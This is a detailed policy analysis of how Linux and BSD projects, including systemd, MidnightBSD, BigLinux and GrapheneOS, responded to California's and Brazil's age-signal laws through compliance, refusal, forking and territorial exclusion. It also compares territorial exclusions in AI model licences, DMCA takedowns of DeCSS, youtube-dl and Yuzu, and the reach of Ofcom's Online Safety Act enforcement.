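Developers most resisted the age question. Taylor also sent patches to Ubuntu and to Arch Linux's installer. *Ubuntu must not implement OS-level age verification or age signaling*, a protest on Ubuntu's forum, describes one patch that would have prevented users from completing the setup form without a birth date. Ubuntu closed its patches without merging them, and Arch left its patch as an open draft. Developers had accepted an optional field but had not built the question that the Act required. Fedora's leader, Jef Spaleta, outlined a similarly light arrangement, in which account setup would fill in a local file and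 a local interface would read it, but Fedora did not adopt it at the time.

MidnightBSD, a small desktop operating system outside the Linux family, went further. On 9 March 2026 it merged *aged*, a daemon (a program that runs in the background). According to Wombatech, the daemon starts before anyone logs in and keeps users' ages in a local database. The administrator enters each age with a command, other programs can request the user's age bracket, and the package installer can refuse software to younger users. The daemon doesn't verify ages or contact any outside server. Even this may fall short in California, because it lets an administrator enter ages but doesn't require every account holder to provide one.

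MidnightBSD's developers said the daemon would not comply with Brazil's law because that law required identity checks. They overstated the requirement, since the Brazilian decree also allows age estimation and inference, but they were probably right that self-declared age alone would not satisfy it. They also kept a licence clause barring residents of California and Brazil, so the licence was about to exclude the Californians for whom the system had an age mechanism.

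The Brazilian distribution BigLinux wrote parental controls that run entirely on the family's computer. An adult turns them on, picks one of four age ranges identical to California's, and can then block apps, filter websites and limit screen time. BigLinux's *Comunicado à Comunidade* says that the adult's declaration satisfies Article 12 without identity numbers or biometrics. A lawyer on the team helped interpret the law.

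The argument has some force, because Brazil's decree defines self-declaration as information from the user, and here an adult provides it instead. But the adult gives no evidence either, and a child who installs BigLinux alone can leave the controls off. The announcement also doesn't mention an age signal for other apps, which Article 12 requires. The maintainer, Bruno Gonçalves, first released BigLinux when he was 17. He called the controls the hardest program he had ever built, because he thought laws like this would have kept him from becoming who he is.

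### Who did what

Much of the public record comes from advocates and news sites, whose labels don't always match what the projects said. Ageless Linux, a protest distribution that strips out age collection, listed the privacy-focused projects Kicksecure and Whonix as complying. Rainbolt, who works on both, had said on 1 March that they were looking into an interface. Whonix users objected that even an age bracket could help identify them, and on 16 March Rainbolt reported that the two projects were now unlikely to build one. Wombatech's later copy of the tracker includes the reversal.

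Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, said in *Ubuntu's response to California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043)* that it had no concrete plans and had not decided whether Ubuntu would change at all, although It's FOSS's *How Linux and BSD Distros Are Responding* listed Ubuntu among the distributions planning to comply. System76, which makes computers and the distribution Pop!_OS, opposed the laws, as Wombatech reports, but it also acknowledged that it might have to comply.

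The table gives each project's position on the date shown.

| Response | Project | Position | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying | MidnightBSD | Added an age daemon, kept its licence ban | 9 March 2026 | Wombatech |
| Complying in part | systemd | Merged an optional birth-date field | 18 March 2026 | Controlplane Labs |
| Complying, by its own account | BigLinux | Released local parental controls | After 17 March 2026 | BigLinux |
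| Exploring | elementary OS | Wanted a stopgap by January 2027 | 1 March 2026 | Foré |
| Exploring | Fedora | Discussed a local file and interface | March 2026 | Wombatech |
| Exploring | Pop!_OS | Lobbied against the laws, considered minimal changes | March 2026 | It's FOSS |
| Undecided | Ubuntu | Asked its lawyers | 4 March 2026 | Canonical |
| Undecided | Debian | Debated on mailing lists, took no official position | 10 March 2026 | Ageless Linux |
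| Undecided, leaning to refusal | Kicksecure, Whonix | Unlikely to build an interface | 16 March 2026 | Rainbolt |
| Silent | Arch Linux, NixOS, SteamOS | Made no official statement | March 2026 | Wombatech |
| Refusing | Adenix, Artix, GrapheneOS, Omarchy | Said they would not add age checks | March 2026 | Wombatech |
| Refusing | Garuda | Said California's law did not apply to it | March 2026 | Controlplane Labs |
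| Excluding | Arch Linux 32 | Blocked visitors from California and Brazil | 17 March 2026 | Wombatech |
| Excluding | DB48X, a calculator program | Forbade use by residents of California and Colorado | March 2026 | Ageless Linux |

### What the penalty does to the comparison

The earlier comparison set the cost of complying, C, against the expected penalty, p × F. AB 1043 gives real figures for part of F. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a distribution has 2,000 child users in California and never asks anyone's age. The 2,000 is invented. If a court found one negligent violation per child, the maximum penalty would be

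2,000 × $2,500 = $5 million.

If the court found the violations intentional, it would be

2,000 × $7,500 = $15 million.

Suppose also that adding the question and the signal would take $20,000 worth of work. Complying is cheaper than doing nothing if the chance of enforcement is above 1 in 250 ($20,000 ÷ $5 million). For intentional violations, the threshold falls to 1 in 750. Announcing a refusal to comply makes intent easier to prove and probably makes a lawsuit more likely.

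Shared code changes the result more than any plausible adjustment to the fine. If systemd and the desktop portal supply most of what a distribution needs, its own cost might fall to $2,000. Complying then pays if the chance of being fined is at least 1 in 2,500, or 1 in 7,500 if the violations are intentional. Smaller projects therefore have a good reason to wait for larger ones. It's FOSS reports that elementary OS seemed to be relying on Ubuntu's implementation, and that people in the NixOS community wanted to see what the big distributions decided.

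An attorney general would have trouble obtaining these maximum penalties, because the state would have to show how many children the violation affected, and a distribution without accounts or usage tracking doesn't have that number. A volunteer group probably couldn't pay $5 million anyway. A court order to add the question might therefore matter more than the fine, if the court could find someone with the power to carry it out.

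### What separated the projects

Corporate backing predicts public caution better than it predicts compliance. Canonical consulted its lawyers, and according to Controlplane Labs, Fedora's leader did too. None of the large commercial vendors announced a refusal, but Valve, which makes SteamOS, said nothing. MidnightBSD and BigLinux, which have no large company behind them, built something in response to the laws.

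Location mattered mainly because it affected the chance of enforcement. Garuda, whose servers are in Finland and Germany, replied that it had no operations in California. Neither law exempts foreign suppliers, and Brazil's expressly covers them, but California would find it harder to collect a fine from volunteers in Europe than from System76, which sells computers there with Pop!_OS installed. BigLinux, by contrast, is based in Brazil, and its team said it built the controls to keep the project from becoming illegal.

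How hard it was to comply also depended on how a system was built and who used it. Ubuntu already has a graphical setup form, so one more question is easy to add. NixOS users typically describe their system in a configuration file, so there is no obvious point at which to ask. Rainbolt considered a stored birth date unacceptable for Whonix, because it could help an attacker identify the user of an infected computer. Storing one could also lose Whonix its users' trust. For a school running Debian, a stored date would be convenient, because pupils move between age brackets too often for staff to update each account by hand.

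The sample has too few projects to separate these influences. The companies also tend to have the graphical installers and the American customers, and activists chose many of the projects on the list. Projects also risked little by making announcements about California's law, which would not take effect until 2027. Brazil's law was already in force, and some projects acted on it. BigLinux released its controls, while Arch Linux 32, a volunteer project with no user database, blocked Brazilian visitors on the day the law took effect.

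## Refusing, forking and excluding a territory

Arch Linux 32's block was one of several ways to deal with an age law without adding an age question. Some projects announced that they would not comply. Critics of systemd published forks without the birthDate field, and other developers banned residents of certain places from using their software. News reports often called all of these resistance, but their legal effects differ, and some of the projects named were not resisting anything.

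### Refusal and what resembles it

Refusal means continuing to distribute software where a law applies while deciding not to comply with it. Many projects never made that decision. In the Arch Linux forum thread *Official position on these new age verification laws*, Hairyplotter asked where the project stood, and a moderator replied that it had no stance for or against the laws.

Ageless Linux, which is based on Debian, refused most clearly. Its developers declared themselves in "full, knowing, and intentional noncompliance" with California's AB 1043, according to It's FOSS's *Ageless Linux Emerges to Protest OS-Level Age Verification Laws*. They also planned to give children in schools a $12 computer that would meet every condition for the law to apply and then violate it. Most projects want to minimize the chance of enforcement, but Ageless Linux tried to raise it, presumably because a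 lawsuit would let a court decide whether a state can make volunteers ask for users' ages.

On 20 March 2026, three days after Brazil's law took effect, GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, promised that people anywhere could use it without giving personal information, identification or an account. It added that if a region's rules prevented the sale of its devices, "so be it" (Privacy Guides, *GrapheneOS Won’t Implement Age Verification*, 2026). Even a self-declared age is personal information, so this promise conflicts with both the Californian and Brazilian laws.

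GrapheneOS's refusal may also affect Motorola. Earlier that month, Motorola and the GrapheneOS Foundation had announced a phone with GrapheneOS already installed. The phone is expected in 2027, according to It's FOSS's *Android-Based GrapheneOS Refuses Age Verification, May Exit Regions That Enforce It* (2026). A regulator could do little about downloads from a foreign website, but it could easily stop Motorola from selling a phone. Motorola could respond by not selling the phone in Brazil or by shipping it there with a different operating system. GrapheneOS can probably sustain its refusal for people who install the software themselves, but it has less control over phones sold in shops.

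Artix, a Linux distribution without systemd, promised never to require verification or identification from its users. It could keep that promise and still comply with California's law, which requires only that the system ask for an age. Doing the same under Brazil's law would be harder, because a typed birth date is probably not enough there. Developers and journalists called both laws "age verification", which made some promises seem more defiant than they were.

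Garuda said it would add no age checks because no law in its own jurisdictions required them, and Wombatech reports that the decision holds unless the law requires otherwise. Ferramentas Linux's *Garuda Linux Rejects Age Verification* (2026) presents this as a definitive stand for digital freedom, but it also describes a developer's warning that the fines could ruin a volunteer's life and that defying a court order could lead to jail. The developer objected to people who demanded that volunteers break the law for them. Garuda was claiming that the existing laws didn't apply to it, and it would presumably comply if Germany or Finland passed a similar one. A Brazilian regulator could dispute that claim, since Brazil's law covers foreign suppliers, but to enforce the law it would have to reach servers in Europe or have Brazilian internet providers block them.

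No fine, lawsuit or prosecution against any of these projects is known, but that is weak evidence that refusal is safe. California's law does not take effect until January 2027, so nobody could have broken it yet. Correio Braziliense's *Sistemas deixam de operar com ECA Digital* (2026) reported that enforcement in Brazil would start only after a six-month adaptation period, which would have ended in September. But Borisov's *Linux Distributions Begin Blocking Brazil Access Over New Digital Law* describes a six-month transition that was already over when the law took effect in March. Ana Krasovic, a lawyer, told Correio Braziliense that she expected anonymity, national borders and the speed at which information spreads to make enforcement hard.

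AB 1856, which became law on 10 September 2026 (CalMatters, 2026), removed the occasion for a test case in California. Under the wording in Linux Pro Magazine, it exempts from the Act's duties anyone who distributes an operating system on terms that let recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Ageless Linux almost certainly qualifies, and GrapheneOS probably does too. What Ageless Linux planned to do in violation of the Act will therefore be legal from the first day the Act applies. Projects announced their refusals in 2026 before anyone could punish them, and some might have complied after a letter from the attorney general.

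### A fork that distributions did not adopt

A fork counts as adopted only when others rely on it. The dispute over systemd's birthDate field produced many forks and almost no adoption.

Jeffrey Sardina, an AI researcher at Trinity College Dublin, created Liberated systemd on 21 March 2026, three days after systemd accepted the field. The fork removes the field and otherwise follows the official version. It's FOSS's *Someone Forked Systemd to Strip Out Its Age Verification Support* found that the fork initially changed 12 files and was already 37 commits (saved changes) behind systemd. By April the fork was a single patch to 14 files. According to Ageless Linux, which supports the fork, ten of those files held code, tests and documentation, and the other four only identified the project. By then Sardina was bringing in systemd's latest changes at least once a week. Before publishing, he ran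 systemd's own tests, which build the program and check that a virtual machine can start with it.

Ageless Linux counted at least eleven forks. Most made one change and were not maintained afterward. Only Liberated systemd and sonicd were keeping up with the official version. Because sonicd took its code from Liberated systemd, the survival of both depended on Sardina.

No major distribution had adopted any of the forks by April. Liberated systemd had 719 stars on GitHub, which work like public bookmarks. A package for installing it on Arch Linux had 15 votes, according to the Arch User Repository's *Package Details* (2026). Neither number measures installations, but both are tiny for a fork of a program that runs on most Linux computers. Ageless Linux's admission that no major distribution had switched is believable, because it had good reason to exaggerate the fork's success.

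In June, shortly after systemd's version 261, Sardina published a first numbered release, which gave users a fixed version to install instead of a copy that changed every week. Borisov, in *Someone Forked systemd Over Its New Birth Date Field*, still judged the fork impractical for most people, because systemd is the first process to start on most Linux systems and a faulty replacement can leave a computer unable to boot. Sardina himself recommended trying it in a virtual machine first. The fork adds no security patches of its own, so users have to wait for him to add systemd's.

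Even distributions that disliked age laws saw little reason to adopt the fork. Garuda refused to switch because it considered the field inert, and OpenMandriva, which already builds a minimal systemd, was not worried about the field either. A distribution can leave an optional field empty without harm, while adopting the fork would mean relying on one volunteer for a program that can stop every user's computer from starting.

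### Why some changes are cheap to remove

Sardina could maintain his fork alone because nothing else in systemd needed the birth date, as he explained in the README of Liberated systemd. When systemd's developers changed other parts of the program, they rarely touched the lines he had removed, so he could usually merge their changes without editing anything by hand.

A rough formula for the weekly work of keeping such a fork up to date is

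n × q × h + t,

where n is the number of upstream changes, q the share of them that conflict with the fork, h the hours needed to resolve each conflict and t the time for testing. Suppose, with invented figures, that upstream makes 100 changes a week and testing takes an hour. If one change in 500 conflicts and each conflict takes half an hour, the conflicts cost six minutes a week and the total is 1.1 hours. Now suppose the developers had built age checks into logging in, permissions and software installation, so that one change in ten conflicts and each takes two hours. The total is 21 hours a week, which is half of a full-time job, and a volunteer would probably give up.

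Programs outside systemd can also make a feature hard to remove if they depend on it. Sardina's fork, Liberated systemd, returns an error when a program requests a birth date. Sardina decided against returning a false date because he wanted to stop developers from assuming that the field exists. Ageless Linux keeps the field but makes its contents meaningless, which avoids breaking programs that expect it. The difference hardly matters while few programs request a birth date. But if popular browsers or app stores required an age bracket to run, people using Liberated systemd would be unable to use them.

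systemd itself shows how strong this kind of dependence can become. The Arch package for Liberated systemd lists 1,839 other packages that require it or the official components it replaces. A fork can drop one field and still satisfy all of them, whereas a distribution that drops systemd entirely, as Artix does, has to find another way to start and supervise services. A legislature that wants a safeguard to survive forking will therefore get further if widely used software depends on it than if someone merely adds it to the source code. AB 1043 pushes a little in this direction, because it requires app developers to request the age bracket.

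The original patch was easy to undo, yet people harassed its author, Dylan Taylor, published his private details and sent him death threats, according to the Ageless Linux project. The project opposes the patch, so it had no obvious reason to invent this. Taylor shut off bug reports and proposed changes on all his GitHub projects. Garuda's developers also complained of personal attacks on people who wrote the software their distribution uses.

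As a compromise, Taylor then proposed an age setting in Calamares, an installer framework for Linux distributions. Each distribution could have decided whether the setting was on or off by default, so those opposed to it would not have needed a fork. He also predicted that independent and corporate-backed distributions would increasingly diverge on the issue. The threats matter to any forecast of compliance because they can frighten off the few people willing to implement such a law. A volunteer deciding whether to write the next such patch now has to consider personal safety as well as the hours of work.

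### Excluding by licence and by network

Territorial exclusion means forbidding or blocking use in a place in order to stay outside its law. A project can ban use in its licence while leaving the download open, or it can block connections from the territory without changing the licence. Correio Braziliense reported that MidnightBSD and Arch Linux 32 had both blocked Brazilians, but MidnightBSD's announced measure was a change to its licence.

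On 27 February 2026, MidnightBSD announced that Californians could not use the system on desktop computers from January 2027 "until [they] have a better plan", according to sk's *MidnightBSD Excludes California from Desktop Use Due to Digital Age Assurance Act*. The project soon widened the exclusion to residents of any place that requires age verification for operating systems. It's FOSS's *MidnightBSD Bans Users in Brazil and California, Warns More Regions Could Follow* reproduces the text, which names Brazil and California and adds Colorado, Illinois and New York if their bills pass. MidnightBSD told Brazilians that it was not a company and had no revenue to pay for verification services.

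In its wiki page *Age Verification* (2026), MidnightBSD explained that it would comply with the laws it could afford to satisfy and ban users in places with laws it could not, including Brazil. It was trying to comply with California's law. It decided that laws in Utah, Texas and Louisiana did not apply because they covered mobile systems and MidnightBSD does not run on phones.

The better plan arrived on 31 March, when MidnightBSD released version 4.0.4 with its age daemon running by default and a question about age in the tool that creates accounts. No package had an age rating yet, so the system could not block any of them for children. The Distro Write Project's *MidnightBSD 4.0.4* (2026) still described restrictions on users in Brazil and some American states. The ban on Californians, for whom the project had built the daemon, makes more sense as a stopgap, since a few lines of text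 could be added much faster than the daemon, which took weeks to program. In *MidnightBSD Builds Tools to Comply With Age-Verification Laws*, sk adds that regional bans could not last at a project that describes itself as "The BSD for Everyone".

Arch Linux 32, which keeps Arch running on old 32-bit computers, blocked visitors from Brazil and California from its website. It told Brazilians that it lacked the resources for auditable age checks. The California block was precautionary, since the state's law would not take effect for more than nine months. Borisov's report, which relied partly on Reddit posts, also named Bazzite, a distribution based on Fedora. A reader replied with a link to a post in which Bazzite said its block was an accident, caused by a mistake in the settings of its download network.

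The developers of DB48X, software that recreates an old family of Hewlett-Packard calculators, put their exclusion in a separate legal notice. The notice bars Californians starting in January 2027 and Coloradans starting in January 2028. PC Gamer quotes the developers as explaining that DB48X "does not, cannot and will not implement age verification". They thought the program was probably an operating system under both laws. That is debatable, because California's law covers general-purpose devices and a calculator may not be one. But a volunteer without a lawyer cannot easily settle the question.

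In *For Residents of California*, Skoll planned to block Californians from downloading software from a personal website. Skoll worried about app developers' duty to request an age signal, which could apply to someone who had never made an operating system.

### Whether an exclusion would hold up

A licence ban has almost no force against users. To enforce it, MidnightBSD would have to find a Brazilian user and sue them for breach of the licence, which would cost money and gain the project nothing. A network block at least stops casual visitors, but people can get round it by using a VPN, which makes their connection appear to come from another country, or by finding a copy on someone else's server. People who already have the software can keep using it.

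The projects mainly wanted protection from governments, though, and a ban might help with that. A project could cite it as evidence that it was not offering its software in California, or that any violation was unintentional. The argument would be weaker if the project knew that Californians were ignoring the ban. A working block is better evidence because the project has acted to keep them out. No court has ruled on any of these exclusions, and neither California's nor Brazil's law exempts a supplier simply for telling residents not to use its software.

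A project can block a territory's network traffic and remain open source, because an open-source licence gives people rights in the copies they receive but does not oblige the project to serve every visitor. Banning residents in the licence does affect the project's open-source status, because it breaks the Open Source Definition's rule against discrimination. MidnightBSD could probably add such a ban lawfully, because its code derives largely from FreeBSD, whose permissive licence lets others add their own terms. Brazilians can still get the original code from FreeBSD.

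DB48X has a harder problem because it kept the GPLv3, which forbids anyone who passes on the program from placing further restrictions on recipients. The licence also lets recipients delete such restrictions, but it is disputed whether they may delete one that the copyright holder added. If DB48X includes other people's GPLv3 code, its developers had no right to restrict that code.

MidnightBSD wrote its clause to protect itself, but the clause could undermine the project's new legal protection. California's exemption depends on licence terms that permit "a recipient to copy, redistribute, and modify the software". The clause forbids Californians to use MidnightBSD but does not mention copying or modifying, so the project may still qualify, though that is open to dispute. Colorado's exemption, quoted in *The Quiet Clause That May Save Linux From Age‑Verification Laws* (Hall, 2026), is stricter.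 It requires that the provider impose no technical or contractual restrictions on installing modified versions, and a ban on use by Coloradans looks very much like such a restriction. The safest course for MidnightBSD in both states is now to delete the clause. This does not apply to Brazil, which has no comparable exemption.

Perens describes a Berkeley licence that barred the South African police, a clause that remained after apartheid ended. A project that owns all its code can remove such a ban in minutes, but people who have already built on a version that includes it may have to keep the ban or get permission to remove it.

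### Model licences that leave places out

Companies that release open-weight AI models often write their own licences, so the Open Source Definition does not stop them from excluding a country. Meta excluded the European Union from its licence for the multimodal models in Llama 3.2, which accept images as well as text. Its acceptable-use policy of September 2024 grants no rights in those models to individuals domiciled in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there. Meta had told Axios that July that it would keep its multimodal models out of the EU because of an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. It applied the same exclusion to Llama 4 in April 2025.

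The exclusion depends on where the developer is based. A company in Paris may not fine-tune the models, but a company in California may build them into a product and sell it to Parisians, because Meta exempts the end users of such products. The exclusion therefore disadvantages European developers, while European consumers can still use the models.

Tencent's restrictions are broader than Llama's. Its licences for the video generator HunyuanVideo (2024) and the language model Hunyuan-A13B (2025) apply only within a "Territory" that covers the world except the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Tencent forbids using the models or their output outside that territory. A company in California would breach the licence if it used Hunyuan to serve customers in Paris, but not if it used Llama.

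Such exclusions were far from universal in 2025. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, and Alibaba and OpenAI released their Qwen3 and gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0. Neither licence excludes any country. European developers whom Meta or Tencent excluded therefore had capable alternatives, which limited the harm to Europe and any pressure on its legislators to loosen the rules.

Excluding a territory may help an AI company more than it helps MidnightBSD. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models cover developers that clearly and unequivocally rule out distribution and use of their models in the EU. If another company builds such a model into a system and sells it there, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider, with a provider's duties. Tencent's wording seems close to what the guidelines describe. Meta's fits less well because it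 expressly allows products containing the models to reach European users.

The licence does not stop the files from spreading. Someone outside Europe can publish a derivative of a model whose licence excludes Europe, and a hobbyist in Berlin can download it as easily as anyone else unless the host checks where the request comes from. A bank in Frankfurt is more likely than the hobbyist to have a lawyer read the licence first. Exclusion by licence therefore works best on organisations with something to lose, which are also the ones a European regulator could most easily have reached.

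## Content laws, copied code and duties passed to server operators

Age-signal laws require a project to add something to its software. Laws about content usually work differently. Some forbid anyone to distribute a certain kind of program, such as one that breaks copy protection, and a developer can break these laws without running a service. Others put duties on whoever runs a service where people post, such as a forum, and don't mention the software behind it. Developers who write forum software for other people to run generally have no duties under these laws.

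### Banning a program that people have already copied

Film studios encrypted their DVDs with a system called CSS and gave the keys only to licensed makers of players. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online extracted the keys from a licensed player. He then published DeCSS, a program that decrypted the discs, apparently because he wanted to play DVDs on Linux. He released only the compiled program, but source code was circulating within months. *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (Newman, 2001), an American appeal court's opinion, states that hundreds of websites began posting DeCSS near the end of 1999. The studios sent cease-and-desist letters to many of these sites, and a number of them refused to remove the program.

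In January 2000 eight studios sued Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine and had posted DeCSS on its website. They sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 American law that forbids offering the public a tool "primarily designed" to get around technical protection on copyrighted works. The studios did not have to show that Corley had copied a film. He obeyed a preliminary order to take the program down but kept linking to other sites that had it and urged more sites to post it. The trial court then banned the links too, and the appeals court upheld both bans in 2001.

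Corley argued that code is speech. The appeal court agreed that it can be, but held that the ban targeted what DeCSS made a computer do, not the information it might convey to a programmer. It compared the ban to one on skeleton keys, which would apply even to keys with a slogan on them.

The trial judge knew that DeCSS was still widely available. He banned it anyway, partly because he expected the decision to deter others. He also thought that easy copying made it more important to act against distribution, since everyone who received the program could pass on a perfect copy. Opponents of such bans argue that easy copying makes them useless. The ruling can't settle this disagreement, because it doesn't measure how many people were deterred. The ban stopped a well-known magazine from showing people where to find DeCSS, though a determined user could still find it.

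In October 2020 GitHub disabled youtube-dl, a program that downloads video from many websites, after a demand from the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) and without any court ruling. Engadget's *GitHub revamps copyright takedown policy after restoring YouTube-dl* reports that the RIAA claimed the program broke the DMCA by getting around YouTube's protection and that its documentation invited people to pirate songs. EFF (2020), a digital-rights group writing for the maintainers, replied that the program did not circumvent anything and that the references to songs were fair use because they appeared only in its automatic tests. The maintainers were replacing those references anyway.

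The code remained available throughout. The Freedom of the Press Foundation noted at the time that people could still download it from youtube-dl's own site, and The Next Web (2020) reported new copies on GitHub itself and on its rival GitLab. But the project lost the place where its developers worked together. Some developers also reported personal legal threats, according to Techdirt's *GitHub, EFF Push Back Against RIAA, Reinstate Youtube-dl Repository*.

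GitHub restored youtube-dl after about three weeks, too soon to show whether development would have survived a permanent ban. Neowin's *GitHub restores youtube-dl repository after DMCA takedown* reports that one fork came back early because its owner had patched it to meet the RIAA's objections, but most of the GitHub forks named in the demand were still inaccessible when the main project returned. Keeping many copies of a project offers little protection if one company hosts them and can disable them all.

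Yuzu, an emulator that let people play Nintendo Switch games on a computer or an Android phone, did not return. It had been free and open source since 2018. On 26 February 2024 Nintendo sued Tropic Haze, the company behind Yuzu, for copyright infringement and for breaking the DMCA's rules on circumvention. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Nintendo Weakens Emulator Upstart Yuzu, Setting Off Panic Within the Emulator Community*, Nintendo's main example was a new Zelda game. Nintendo alleged that Yuzu could run the game a week and a half before its release, and that people illegally downloaded it more than a million times in that period. No court tested the allegation, because Tropic Haze settled about a week after Nintendo sued.

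Kotaku (2024) reports that the settlement required Tropic Haze to pay $2.4 million, stop offering Yuzu and hand over its website. Any member who broke the terms could be punished for contempt of court. The company also accepted that Yuzu was "primarily designed" to circumvent protection, according to Game World Observer's *Switch emulator maker Yuzu agrees to pay $2.4 million to Nintendo*. At the same time, the developers ended support for Citra, an emulator for an older Nintendo console.

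TechPowerUp noted that successors named Nuzu and Suyu were online within days. They had Yuzu's code, but its developers, who knew it best, could not join because the settlement barred them from setting up new groups to make similar software. People who already had Yuzu could keep using it, and newcomers could try a successor or a rival emulator such as Ryujinx, which Reddit users had rated below Yuzu for performance.

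A surviving copy is more useful if the program needs little upkeep. DeCSS needed very little because nobody could change the encryption on discs already sold, so a copy from 1999 would keep working on them. youtube-dl can stop working on a website as soon as the site changes how it delivers video. An emulator such as Yuzu falls in between, since an abandoned copy still runs old games but may fail on new ones. Legal action against the developers therefore did more damage to Yuzu than it could have done to DeCSS, even though the code of both survived.

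### Duties on whoever runs the server

Britain's Online Safety Act requires services that carry users' posts to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and to protect children. The regulator, Ofcom, enforces it. In the talk *Online safety laws and FOSS projects*, Brown (2026), an English lawyer who advises free-software groups, explains that the Act can cover, as well as large social networks, a project's user forum, its wiki or a website where volunteers translate its software together.

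*Navigating the UK Online Safety Act*, a guide from IFTAS, a non-profit that supports volunteer moderators, estimates that the work takes a small service four to eight hours. The operator writes a risk assessment, bans illegal content in the rules, responds to reports, names a contact for Ofcom, publishes terms of service and considers whether many children are likely to use the site. Small, low-risk services don't have to scan posts in advance. Sites that attract many children have much heavier duties, and IFTAS advises anyone planning one to get a lawyer.

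Some forum owners closed anyway. In *UK Online Safety Regulations and impact on Forums*, a discussion among people who run forums, one participant argued that only dead or dying forums were closing and their owners were using the Act as an excuse. Another replied that they would not have closed without the Act, which put too much responsibility on a single volunteer. Both could be right about different forums. An owner who is already losing interest may well give up over a day's paperwork, so the hours of work alone don't predict who will close.

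### What Mastodon can and cannot do for other servers

Mastodon is free software for running a social network. Anyone can install it on a server and set rules for the people who register there. Users on different servers can follow and reply to each other. Mastodon GmbH, the German company that develops the software, runs only two of these servers.

Mastodon's *Updating some legal features* (2025) announced an optional minimum age for new accounts. If an operator turns it on, the server asks for a date of birth, compares it with the minimum and discards it. The developers stressed that they were "not implementing age verification". They turned the option on for their own two servers, with a minimum age of 16, and left other operators to decide according to local law.

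The company restated this division of responsibility in July 2026, when it published new terms of service. Kollmann (2026), in *Announcing new Terms of Service for our servers*, writes that the terms apply only to the company's own servers and that it cannot and does not want to set rules for others. An earlier version had left people unsure whether it covered the whole network. For its own servers, the company was in contact with the German regulator about the European Union's Digital Services Act during the first half of 2026, and planned to add the information required by that law in December.

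Mastodon is right that it cannot comply with some duties on behalf of other servers. The company cannot remove a post from a server someone else runs or judge whether that server attracts children. But it controls what the software lets an operator do. IFTAS tells operators that the report button in most programs of this kind already meets the Act's requirement for a way to report content. Suppose, with invented figures, that Mastodon could build such a button in 100 hours, and that without it 500 operators would each have to spend ten hours on a substitute. The operators would spend 5,000 hours in total, and some would probably give up.

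Default settings matter because many people never change them. When Ofcom tested this on social media users, most kept the safer profile settings that researchers had applied for them, according to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, the law firm Reed Smith's log of the Act's enforcement. Server administrators have more technical skill than the average user, but a volunteer in a hurry may also keep the defaults. Brown gives the example of Jitsi, a free video-conferencing program. If an operator lets anyone start a meeting, strangers may use the server to share images of child abuse. Brown also questions whether new users need to be able to send encrypted images to everyone immediately after signing up.

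The developer of a program with a dangerous default has contributed to the harm but isn't necessarily liable for it. Under the Online Safety Act, the duty stays with the service even when it relies on someone else's technology. In September 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into the company that runs Pornhub, which had begun to rely on age signals from Apple. The investigation does not cover how Apple checks ages. By the same reasoning, a server operator could not excuse a missing report button by blaming Mastodon, and Ofcom would have no obvious case against Mastodon for leaving it out.

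American copyright law holds suppliers responsible for their users' infringement mainly when they intended it. In March 2026 the Supreme Court threw out a billion-dollar verdict against the internet provider Cox over its customers' piracy. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* explains that a provider is now liable only if it encouraged the infringement or offered a service with no substantial lawful use. Knowing that some customers will break the law is not enough. If courts applied this test to software, developers would rarely be liable for a careless default, but they might be liable for one they advertised as a way to break the law. The DMCA's separate rule on circumvention tools still applies to a program like Yuzu.

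These are limits of particular laws, and a legislature can put the duty on someone else, as California did when it made operating-system developers responsible for age signals. A law could also require server software to include a report button, though it would make no sense to require its developers to answer the reports.

### How far the duties on operators reached by late 2026

Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers by early October 2026, totalling more than £7 million. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, says in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, that only two of the providers had paid, and that their fines came to £135,000. This is less than 2% of the total. Griffiths explains that Ofcom had concentrated on smaller services that posed specific risks, the vast majority of them based overseas. Ofcom expects larger companies to pay more readily,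 and they are more likely to have British assets that it can seize.

Two weeks later Ofcom's chief executive told another committee that, of the nine that hadn't paid, four had blocked British visitors and three were running unchanged, according to a news report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). One of the holdouts was the American message board 4chan, which Ofcom had fined £450,000 in March for having no effective age checks. 4chan sued Ofcom in Washington. The judge dismissed the case but remarked that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the American constitution.

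Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, treats this remark as ending the matter in practice. Byrne is 4chan's lawyer, and the remark was not part of the decision, but Ofcom's chief executive has also accepted that foreign courts may prevent it from recovering some fines. But open refusal seems to have been unusual. By Byrne's count, Ofcom had sent orders to about 200 American platforms, and only four refused, all of them Byrne's clients.

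An unpaid fine can still change what British users can reach. In May 2026 Ofcom fined an American forum about suicide £950,000. The forum did not pay, but it tightened its block on British visitors until the vast majority could no longer get in without a VPN. In July Ofcom (2026) announced that this was the most it could achieve, because the Act does not let it regulate what people in other countries see. Major search engines had also removed their links to the forum. Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site, but only while the site is breaching its duties, and not paying a fine does not count as a breach. Ofcom has asked Parliament to consider changing that.

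Volunteers who run ordinary forums have been at much less risk. Most of the fined services named in Reed Smith's log are pornography sites, and none is a Mastodon server or a software project's forum. IFTAS reports that Ofcom staff said repeatedly at a 2025 conference that low-risk services run by volunteers were not their focus. That assurance was informal, and Ofcom could withdraw it. Volunteers in Britain also have more reason to worry than 4chan does, because Ofcom could collect fines from them through the ordinary courts.

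A large penalty can outweigh a low chance of enforcement. Mississippi's age-verification law for social media allows fines of up to $10,000 per user, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bluesky's Mississippi Exit Highlights Cost of Age Verification*. Dreamwidth, an open-source site where people share journals and fiction, blocked everyone in the state and described the fines as "an existential threat", EFF reports. Dreamwidth was not protected by having open-source code, because the law applied to the site it ran.

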